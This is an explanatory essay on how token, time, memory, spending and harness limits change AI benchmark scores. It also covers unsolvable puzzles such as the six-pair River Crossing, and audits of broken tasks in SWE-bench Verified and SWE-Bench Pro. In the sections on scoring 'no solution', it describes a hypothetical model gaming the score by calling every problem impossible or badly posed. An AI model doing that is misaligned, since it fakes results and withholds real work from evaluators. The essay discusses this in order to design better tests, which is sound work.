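An evaluator can change a model's score without changing the task, by changing the resources the model is given. Current benchmarks limit output tokens, working time, memory, processors and spending. The harness also sets how many times a failed request is retried and how much of a long run the model can still see. An attempt that reaches one of these limits usually scores zero. For example, any full move list for Tower of Hanoi with thirteen disks would exceed the 64,000-token limit and score zero.

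### What a limit looks like in a log

The log of a run records each request, reply and error. It usually shows which limit ended the run, but not always.

| Limit or fault | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Output tokens | The stop reason is the token limit, and the text breaks off before a final answer. |
| Hidden limit at the hosting company | The text breaks off although the token count is below the evaluator's own limit. |
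| Time | The run ends at the time limit with a reply or command unfinished. |
| Memory | The system kills the agent's working environment with an out-of-memory error, often during an installation or a test. |
| Spending | Recorded spending has reached the cap, and there is no accepted answer. |
| Request rate | Rate-limit errors continue until the retries run out. |
| History dropped by the harness | There is no error. Early messages are missing from later prompts, and the model works out again what it already knew. |
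| Repetition | The model writes the same passage over and over until it reaches the token limit. |

If the evaluator records only the stop reason, a model that repeats itself until it reaches the token limit appears to have needed more tokens, but a larger limit would probably lead to more repetition. History dropped from the context is the hardest problem to notice because it causes no error.

Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently of developers, met most of the token, time and request failures when it tested open models through different hosting companies. It used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Some hosts returned empty replies, and some cut replies off below their advertised limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on these questions, so Epoch dropped the hosts that allowed fewer. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are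 broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that another model, GLM-4.6, scored from around 80% to below 40%, depending on the host.

Part of that spread comes from how Epoch counted errors. It retried each failed request up to three times and scored any remaining error as a wrong answer. For its published results, it normally clears the errors first. Retrying after a rate-limit error only corrects the measurement, but retrying after a wrong answer gives the model another attempt, which turns pass@1 into pass@2.

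### The budget sweep

Evaluators can run a *budget sweep* to find out whether a limit is lowering a score. They raise one limit in steps, keep everything else the same, and plot accuracy and the share of runs that end at the limit. Verma (2026) did this in *Inference for Reasoning Models* with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark.

| Token limit | Accuracy | Responses that hit the limit |
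|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The same model went from one correct answer to more than 1,200. In a second sweep, Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, which changed the final answer on only seven problems. None of those changes corrected a wrong answer, and one made a correct answer wrong. The average response grew from 290 to 293 tokens, since nearly all responses already finished within 1,024 tokens.

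Between 8 and 128 tokens, accuracy rises by less than five percentage points, but the other column shows that almost no responses had finished, so these scores don't measure the model's mathematical ability. An evaluator who stopped at 128 tokens and looked only at the accuracy column might think the curve had levelled off near zero.

A response that hits the token limit can still be marked correct. At a limit of 256 tokens, only 40.8% of responses finished, but 51.55% of answers were correct. So on at least one problem in ten, an unfinished response was marked correct, presumably because the model had already given its answer and was still writing.

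| Accuracy as the limit rises | Runs that end at the limit | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rises, then levels off | Fall to near zero | The lower limits held the score down. |
| Flat throughout | Near zero | This limit doesn't hold the score down. |
| Flat throughout | Many | The extra resource brings no progress, or the task needs much more of it. |
| Still rising at the highest limit | Some or many | The score is a lower bound. |

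The token limit at which scores level off depends on how the model produces its answer. With reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all its tokens on reasoning before reaching an answer and scored 8.4%. Verma therefore recommends choosing the limit separately for each model, task and reasoning mode, using a sample that is not part of the final test.

### Larger budgets for agents

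Agents that work through many steps use millions of tokens, and on several benchmarks their performance is still improving when they reach the usual token limits. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports performance at different token budgets. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software engineering tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, a budget of up to five million tokens improved performance by about 22%. AISI doesn't specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running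 code.

The institute also tested models on private cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only after the token budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million. The average success rate rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget, and newer models gained more than older ones. AISI cautions that its samples are too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

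A fixed token budget can also produce what looks like a collapse in accuracy. AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task and found that this token count rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and a week-long one takes billions. Longer tasks are therefore more likely to exhaust the budget, so accuracy falls with task length even if the agent would have finished with more tokens. For the most capable models in AISI's cyber tests, the estimated 80% time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to roughly 14 hours with 50 million. The effect may be weaker in other tests, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained little from the largest budgets in METR's.

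Evaluators don't need new runs for every budget in such a sweep. They can run each task once with the largest budget and count how many runs had succeeded within each smaller budget. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way with a smaller budget, which may not hold if the agent can see how much of its budget remains.

### What a flat curve leaves open

If accuracy has stopped rising as a token, time or machine limit is raised, and almost no runs reach that limit, raising it further won't help. Something else may still be holding the score down, and it isn't necessarily the model's ability.

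In another of Verma's experiments, the model produced a single set of GSM8K responses with a limit of 512 tokens, high enough for nearly all of them to finish. Three rules for extracting the final answer gave different scores for these same responses. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%. A looser rule, which looked for equations and phrases such as "final answer", gave 54.59% because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic. With the looser rule, scores at increasing token limits would have levelled off far below what the model could do.

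In another experiment, Verma changed only the order of the five worked examples in the prompt. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Switching the software that performs the model's attention calculations affected accuracy much less. It changed the text of 55% of responses, but the two versions scored 90.2% and 92.6% on 256 problems, a difference too small to show that either is better. These figures come from one small model and won't carry over exactly to others.

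### How the harness changes a score

For agents, the choice of harness can matter more than the token limit. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents must fix 500 real software issues, Epoch found that switching harness changed results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, figures that The Decoder reports as percentage points.

Chance alone produces smaller differences. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on the same benchmark and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run. An evaluator who sees a gain of two or three points after changing the harness or raising the budget therefore needs repeated runs before attributing the gain to that change.

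The harness's effect on ARC-AGI-3 scores was far too large to be chance. This benchmark uses unfamiliar games that a model has to learn without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results under two harnesses, with both sets published on 3 September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a summary.

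| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, still a gap of 36 points.

Under the Standard harness, the gains from extra effort shrank from 4.5 points for the step to extra high to 3.4 points for the step to maximum. Astra could do much better when it kept its earlier reasoning, but an evaluator who saw only the Standard results might put its ceiling not far above 63%. A smaller budget doesn't explain the lower Standard results, since the maximum-effort run cost $26,098 under that harness and $17,332 under the Provider Adapter.

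OpenAI had described the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI was reporting on its own model and gave only the combined effect of the two changes, but ARC Prize's results for Astra make its explanation much more credible.

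Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

### Memory and processors

An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has a recommended amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic used six settings, from strict enforcement of those amounts to no limit.

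Each task runs in a *container*, an isolated environment. The system guarantees the container a set amount of memory and kills it if it reaches a hard limit. Under strict enforcement, the limit equaled the guaranteed amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under this setting, 2.1% with three times the recommended amounts and 0.5% with no limit.

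The success rate was 6 points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest limit. Raising the limit to as much as three times the recommended resources didn't change the success rate by more than chance would explain. Most of the agents that crashed had not been on the way to a correct solution. Going from three times the recommended resources to no limit raised the success rate by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only 1.6 points. Fewer crashes can't account for all of that gain, so the extra resources must have let agents solve tasks in ways that the tighter limits ruled out.

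One task requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical representation of how variables depend on each other. Some models first install a large set of data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. The memory limit therefore affects which model looks better.

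The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, which averages out much of the chance variation, but reports no significance test for this result. Infrastructure can also determine which tasks are included in the score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results cover the 484 of 500 problems that Epoch has validated on its own machines, while OpenAI ran 477 for o3 and o4-mini.

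Outside conditions also affect results when tasks have a time limit. Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the model service responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, though it hasn't measured the effect. It advises distrusting differences of less than 3 points between agents unless their evaluators have documented and matched the machine settings.

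### A spending cap on open problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems, posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. It gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none.

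Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varied agent set-ups. Across all attempts it solved five problems at least once.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to Problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so the cap would have excluded them all. Luck also mattered, because Astra solved two of these problems in only one of three attempts. Epoch changed the budget, the number of attempts and the set-up together, so it isn't possible to tell from the results how much each contributed. Epoch doesn't treat the results as a benchmark score. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

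The agent keeps working until it has a proof or exhausts its budget, so every failure ends at a limit. The share of runs that end at the limit therefore doesn't show whether the agent was close to a proof or had no promising idea. More attempts with larger budgets didn't settle the matter either. Epoch completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems, and none produced a solution. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, counting work by anyone, with or without AI. Twelve of the problems that Astra had failed to solve in Epoch's attempts were therefore solved within two months.

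In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the benchmark run also undercounted Astra's costs. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's token rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that stopped at a recorded $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed a disproof of Problem 1 that had cost $405.

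They reason that any attempt that failed with the larger budget would also have failed with $300. But the agent had a tool that displayed its remaining budget, and the tool still showed about $140 left when the agent had actually spent $300. An agent that knew it was running out might have changed its approach. The two solutions still count because both cost less than $300, but it is less certain how many more Astra might have found with an accurate display.

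### When a limit belongs in the test

Whether evaluators should remove a limit depends on what they want the score to predict. A company that will run agents on small machines, for example, should test them with little memory. Anthropic considers it legitimate to test either efficient solutions or heavy use of resources, as long as evaluators report the settings with the score. The agent also needs to know the limit so that the test can measure whether it can plan around the restriction. Otherwise, the score partly depends on which approach the model happens to try first.

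A spending cap makes sense when evaluators want to know what a result costs. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of solving one of these problems at roughly $10,000, based on two solutions in 68 attempts at $300 each. A cap is less suitable for assessing whether a model is dangerous, because a well-funded attacker can spend far more than a typical benchmark allows. AISI warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to change a risk assessment. Evaluators assessing danger should therefore raise the budget until the score levels off, or report the score as a lower bound.

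It is harder to decide which harness ARC-AGI-3 should use. ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, and it values an interface that treats all developers alike. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products. The people who set the human baseline could remember their thoughts from a moment earlier, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning makes the comparison with people less fair. But the Provider Adapter depends on hidden reasoning that ARC Prize can't read and on features that differ between developers, which makes comparisons between models less direct. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels each with its harness.

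## Tasks that have no solution

Raising a limit on tokens, time or memory can't help with a task that has no solution. The best-known example is River Crossing in the Apple study. In the first version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for all puzzles with four or more pairs, but a boat that size can get at most five pairs across the river. The puzzles with six or more pairs therefore had no solution, and the models scored zero on them.

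The mistake is odd because one description of the puzzle in the paper's appendix assigns the three-person boat to "larger puzzles (N ≤ 5)", which are the sizes that can be solved with it. As Lawsen pointed out, the experiments went beyond N = 5.

### Why six pairs can't cross

Mathematicians have studied these limits for centuries. *River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018) traces the puzzle's first appearance to a collection by the scholar Alcuin from around the year 800, where three jealous husbands and their wives take the place of agents and actors. In the early sixteenth century, Luca Pacioli noticed that four or five couples need a boat that holds three people.

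The limit of five also appears in AI research. In 1998, the computer scientist John McCarthy published a list of variations on a related puzzle, in which cannibals must not outnumber missionaries anywhere missionaries are present. *LLM+AL* (2025) uses 16 of these variations, including one with a boat that holds three people, and notes that five missionaries and five cannibals can cross in that boat, but six of each cannot.

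Six pairs are too many. If there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs.

1. All the agents start on the near bank. The first trip that leaves agents on both banks carries at most three agents, so at most three pairs are then across.
2. While agents remain on both banks, each trip must carry complete pairs, and a boat for three has room for only one. One pair returns, another goes over, and so on. After each return trip, at most two pairs are across.
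3. To finish, one outward trip must take all the agents still on the near bank. With six pairs, that means at least four agents in a boat for three.

If all the agents go back to the near bank, the same limits apply when they set out again. With five pairs, only three agents are left for the trip in step 3, which is as many as the boat holds. A boat that holds four removes the obstacle because it has room for two pairs.

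An evaluator who didn't know this argument could have settled the question by computer. With six pairs, each of the twelve people and the boat is on one of two banks, which gives 2^13 = 8,192 arrangements. (Utsho and colleagues give the general formula as 2^(2n+1) for n pairs.) Only 380 of these obey the rules. If all six agents are on the same bank, the actors can be anywhere, which allows 2 × 64 = 128 arrangements of people. If the agents are split, each actor must be with their own agent, which allows another 62. The boat can be on either side, so the total is 2 × (128 + 62) = 380.

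A search from the starting position reaches 188 of the 380 positions before it runs out of new ones, and the finishing position is not among them. The search takes a fraction of a second, and Shojaee and colleagues already had a simulator that checked every move against the rules.

Efimova reduces the search further by counting people instead of naming them, which turns the puzzle into missionaries and cannibals. With six of each and a boat for three, only 17 positions are reachable. She works through the case of four couples and a boat for two in full, and lists the reachable positions for the others. Her proof that the missionaries and cannibals can't cross also covers the actors and agents, because any legal crossing for pairs becomes a legal crossing for missionaries and cannibals when the names are removed.

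*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, a later study that extends Apple's version of the puzzle, did check solvability in a preliminary analysis. It found the same limits of three and five pairs, and no unsolvable case among the puzzles it tested with a boat that holds four.

### What the error changes

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the puzzle's dynamics change at six pairs and above, that they have dropped those sizes, and that the models had already failed at three pairs. They never call the dropped puzzles unsolvable. Readers of the first version's graphs need to know that, because "the dynamics change" could also describe a puzzle that just gets harder.

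The error invalidates every River Crossing result for six or more pairs, not only the accuracy scores. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted shorter reasoning on large puzzles as a limit on the models' ability to use extra computation. But more reasoning can't solve an impossible puzzle, so shorter reasoning there isn't evidence of such a limit. The position of the first illegal move is also uninformative on these puzzles, because no sequence of legal moves reaches the goal.

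The error in River Crossing doesn't affect the failures with three pairs, since that puzzle has a solution. It also can't explain the collapse on Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, because the results for the other three puzzles don't depend on River Crossing.

But the correction leaves River Crossing with only four sizes, from two to five pairs, and the boat gets bigger between three and four. Most models' accuracy collapsed between two pairs and three. The two-pair puzzle is also a poor baseline, because the prompt includes a solution to it as an example of the answer format. The results are good evidence that the models of early 2025 failed on some short puzzles, but very little evidence about how their accuracy changes as this puzzle gets larger.

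### Proving that a task can or can't be solved

One legal list of crossings that gets everyone across proves that a river-crossing puzzle has a solution, and a program can check the list by replaying it. Even many failed attempts don't prove that a task has no solution, because the next one might succeed. That proof requires ruling out every possible answer, either by searching through all of them or with an argument that covers them all.

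A search is often much smaller than it looks. Twenty actor-agent pairs and a boat can be arranged on two banks in 2^41 ways, about 2.2 trillion. But the pairs are interchangeable, so a program only has to track how many actors and agents are on each bank and where the boat is, which leaves 122 legal positions. *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (Spahn and Zeilberger, 2022) instead uses algebra to count the shortest solutions without listing them. A count of zero, as for four missionaries, four cannibals and a boat for two, means the puzzle has no solution.

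For other puzzles, an argument is far quicker than a search. The 15-puzzle is a 4 × 4 tray with fifteen numbered tiles and one gap, and a move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap. Suppose that the tiles are in order except that 14 and 15 have changed places, and that the gap is in the bottom right corner. The goal is to put all the tiles in order with the gap back in that corner. The tray has 16! arrangements, about 21 trillion, but four steps show that the goal is out of reach:

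1. Treat the gap as tile 16. Every move then swaps tile 16 with one of its neighbours.
2. Colour the squares like a chessboard. Every move takes the gap to a square of the other colour, so it needs an even number of moves to return to its corner. Any solution therefore consists of an even number of swaps.
3. Read the tray row by row and count the pairs of tiles in the wrong order. Swapping any two tiles changes this count by an odd number, so an even number of swaps changes it by an even number.
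4. At the start the count is one, because 15 comes before 14. At the goal it is zero. An even number of swaps can't change one into zero, so there is no solution.

Step 3 holds because swapping two tiles that are adjacent in the reading order changes the count by exactly one. Swapping two tiles with d tiles between them has the same effect as 2d + 1 swaps of adjacent tiles, which is always an odd number.

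A model that only tries moves could work on this puzzle indefinitely without determining that it is impossible. To determine that, it has to look instead for a property that no move can change.

### Questions that no general method settles

In principle, a search can determine whether any puzzle with a finite number of positions has a solution, though it may take too long to be practical. Many other tasks have no limit on the number of possible answers, and for some of these no general method can determine whether a solution exists.

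Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a second program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted. This second program would run forever if the prediction were "stops" and stop if the prediction were "runs forever", so either prediction would be wrong.

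In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. Trying every combination of whole numbers in turn will eventually find a solution if one exists, but otherwise the search runs forever without establishing that there is none.

These theorems rule out a single method that works for all cases, but they don't prevent evaluators from proving that a particular task is solvable, or from choosing a family of tasks, such as River Crossing, that they can check completely.

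An open mathematical conjecture is one that nobody has yet proved or disproved. If the conjecture is false, the task can still be solvable as long as the verifier accepts a disproof as well as a proof, as it does in Epoch AI's benchmark of Erdős problems. But the usual axioms of mathematics may not be enough to prove or disprove a statement. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that they are not enough for the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, so a task that asks for a proof or disproof of it from those axioms has no solution.

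Until someone solves an open problem, evaluators can only record that they don't know whether the task has an answer. They can't determine this from a model's failure, or from the failure of every mathematician who has tried.

### Whether models notice

Lawsen claims that models scored zero on the impossible River Crossing puzzles because they correctly recognised that no solution existed, but he quotes no transcripts from those puzzles in support. The model outputs in his comment come from Tower of Hanoi and concern the length of the answer.

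The Apple results couldn't easily show whether he is right. The prompt includes the question "How should they cross the river?" and requires a complete list of moves, so it leaves no way to answer that they can't cross. The format filter that Shojaee and colleagues applied would probably have removed any response that simply called the puzzle impossible, so such a response would have counted neither for nor against the model.

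Transcripts alone would not show whether a model had detected that a puzzle has no solution, either. In Khan and colleagues' tests, o4-mini called some solvable river puzzles impossible, including the one with five pairs and a boat for three. A model that calls any difficult puzzle impossible will also be right about the six-pair puzzle, which has no solution, without having detected this. To test Lawsen's claim, researchers would have to compare how often a model says "impossible" for five pairs and for six.

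In a 2024 study, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and a colleague tested whether OpenAI's o1 could recognize unsolvable problems by altering Blocks World problems so that no plan could reach the goal. The model identified only about a quarter of them as unsolvable and wrote a full plan for more than half. Two years later, most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested still called almost every logical formula satisfiable, whether or not it was.

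The flaws are harder to see in advanced mathematics. For *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected original problems from mathematicians and students, and reviewers rejected those that were badly posed. The benchmark reuses 99 of the rejected problems as a separate "Refusal" set. Some contradict themselves, some lack a necessary assumption and some have more than one answer, so "no solution" doesn't describe all of them. To get credit, a model has to point out that the problem has no well-defined answer as written. It gets no credit if it presents a specific answer as correct or refuses without addressing the mathematics.

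Eleven models each attempted every problem three times. The table shows the results for seven of the models, along with their average scores on Challenge, a set of 340 valid problems at graduate level or above.

| Model | Challenge, average | Flawed problems, average | Flawed problems, noticed at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% | 73.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11.3% | 43.8% | 60.6% |
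| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.7% | 43.1% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.1% |

No model exceeds 50% on the flawed problems on average, as the abstract reports, but six of the eleven models noticed the flaw at least once on more than half of the problems. GLM-5 averaged 49.5% and noticed the flaw at least once on 73.7% of the problems. If it had always reached the same verdict on a problem, both figures would be 49.5%. If each attempt had independently had a 49.5% chance of success, it would have noticed 87% of the flaws at least once. The actual 73.7% lies between these two cases, so on many problems GLM-5 noticed the flaw in one attempt and missed it in another.

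How well a model solves problems doesn't predict how well it notices flawed ones. GLM-5 has one of the lowest scores on Challenge but the highest on the flawed problems.

Son and colleagues also gave two models more room to reason by raising the output budget from 16,384 to 81,920 tokens and, for gpt-oss-120b, increasing the reasoning effort. The scores below are pass@3.

| Model and setting | Challenge | Flawed problems |
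|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, medium effort | 18.5% | 60.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 26.5% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort, 81,920 tokens | 29.7% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, default budget | 15.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, 81,920 tokens | 22.4% | 9.1% |

Extra computation clearly helped both models solve valid problems but had no consistent effect on whether they noticed flaws. With more computation, gpt-oss-120b went from noticing 60 of the 99 flawed problems to 52 and then 55, while Qwen3-235B went from five to nine. Differences of a few problems could be chance, so the results don't show that more reasoning makes a model worse at noticing flaws.

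Larger models don't consistently score higher on flawed problems either. Among the standard Qwen3 models, the score rose from 5% with 8 billion parameters to 28% with 32 billion, but the smallest model, with 0.6 billion, scored 11%. In a later series trained for reasoning, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 24%, while the one with 235 billion scored 5%. Training seems to matter more than size here, though Son and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

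A model could also score high on the flawed problems by habitually objecting to problems. Son and colleagues don't report how often models called valid problems flawed, so the results can't distinguish this habit from careful checking. Flawed problems that the reviewers missed stay in the Challenge set and are graded like ordinary problems, by an automatic judge that sees only the model's final answer and the official one. If a model correctly objects to one of these problems, the judge marks the response wrong.

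### Scoring "no solution"

Once evaluators give credit for "no solution", a model can earn points by guessing it. If a fifth of the tasks are unsolvable, a model that gives this answer every time scores 20% without attempting any of them. Nine of the eleven models that Son and colleagues tested had average Challenge scores lower than that.

One of Son and colleagues' combined scores can reward a model for calling every problem badly posed. The score is the mean of a model's pass@3 scores on Challenge and on the flawed problems. A model that used this strategy would score zero on Challenge and, if the graders accepted its objections, 100% on the flawed problems, for a combined score of 50%. Of the eleven models, only GPT-5 does better, at 51%. A second combined score also includes 702 easier problems, so the same strategy would get 33%, compared with GPT-5's 61%.

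Guessing stops paying if a false claim of impossibility costs points. Suppose a correct response earns one point, "I couldn't find a solution" earns nothing, and calling a solvable task impossible loses c points. If a model thinks the task is unsolvable with probability q, it can expect this many points from saying so:

q − c(1 − q)

If a correct claim that a task is unsolvable earns one point and a false one loses c points, a model should make the claim only when the probability that it is correct is greater than c / (1 + c). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. If u is the share of unsolvable tasks in the test, a model that always answers "no solution" gains nothing on average once c reaches u / (1 − u), which is a quarter of a point when a fifth of the tasks are unsolvable and one point when half of them are. Evaluators have to state the scoring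 rule in the prompt so that the model can take the penalty into account.

The rule also separates two responses that are easy to confuse. "No solution exists" is a claim about the task, so it is false if the task is solvable, while "I couldn't find a solution" describes the attempt and can be true of any task.

Evaluators should report how often a model says "no solution" on unsolvable tasks and how often it says so on solvable ones. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a score of zero to a model that always says "no solution". A model that says it on half of the unsolvable tasks and 10% of the solvable ones scores 40 percentage points.

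Matched tasks, like the paired formulas that Zhang and colleagues used, make the comparison stricter. In the river-crossing puzzle, an evaluator could give a model one task with five pairs and another with six, both with a boat that holds three, and award credit only if the model lists a legal crossing for five pairs and reports that six can't cross. However, the limits of this puzzle are well known, and a model may remember them from its training data.

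Sliding-tile puzzles provide as many new pairs of solvable and unsolvable positions as an evaluator needs. Swapping any two tiles makes a solvable position unsolvable, or the reverse, and both positions look equally disordered. The 3 × 3 version has 181,440 solvable positions. A computer can find a shortest solution to each, and none takes more than 31 moves. A model that applies the parity argument can sort the positions into solvable and unsolvable, but it still has to produce the moves for the solvable ones.

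A model can correctly call a single task unsolvable by guessing, so evaluators may want to ask for a reason as well. Reasons are harder to grade than lists of moves. For mathematical statements, a computer can check the argument if it is written as a proof in Lean. For most other tasks, a person or another model has to judge the reason, and either can make mistakes.

The wording of the prompt also affects what the test measures. A prompt that mentions that the task may have no solution tests whether the model can recognize an unsolvable task when asked, while a prompt that assumes a solution, as Apple's did, tests whether the model questions the task without being told to. Running both versions would show whether a model that fails to recognize an impossible task never considered the possibility, or considered it and reached the wrong conclusion.

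## Broken tasks in published benchmarks

A task that has a solution can still be impossible to pass if its instructions or verifier are faulty. In 2026, auditors found many such tasks in benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Some audits concentrated on tasks that models had failed, so the share of faulty tasks they found may not match the share in the whole benchmark.

### SWE-bench Verified

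The SWE-bench family of benchmarks turns past changes to open-source software into tasks. The model receives a description of a problem and the code as it stood before the change, and has to write a fix. The verifier runs two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the other checks that the rest of the software still works. Programmers wrote these tests to check one specific change, so the tests may depend on details of that change missing from the description.

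OpenAI tried to remove broken tasks from SWE-bench in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the 138 problems.

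The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accept only one specific implementation. In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't mention that name, so a working fix that gives the function another name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests check features that the description leaves out. One task from the mathematics library SymPy comes from a change that resolved three issues. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

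The 59.4% covers only the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and these are more likely than the rest to be broken. The audit found 82 broken problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. By the audit's standard, that is a minimum for the whole benchmark, because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Epoch AI estimated that roughly 5% to 10% of the problems are invalid, and noted that a looser criterion would bring the share close to 5%. Reviewers have to decide how much a solver can reasonably infer from the surrounding code, so two careful audits can reach different rates.

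### SWE-Bench Pro

After the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks and adds written requirements to each problem description. In July 2026, OpenAI retracted the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken.

An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could access the code and run tests investigated each task, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The engineers and the agents chose overlapping defect categories in 74% of cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly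 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* presents this figure as general agreement between the two reviews, but it measures agreement on the kind of defect.

Neither review looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both counts could be too low. OpenAI sorts the defects into four kinds:

| Defect | What goes wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify. | Correct solutions fail. |
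| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits requirements that the tests check and that a solver can't reasonably infer. | Reasonable solutions fail. |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested feature. | Incomplete solutions pass. |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt contradicts the tests or points to the wrong behaviour. | Solutions that follow the prompt fail. |

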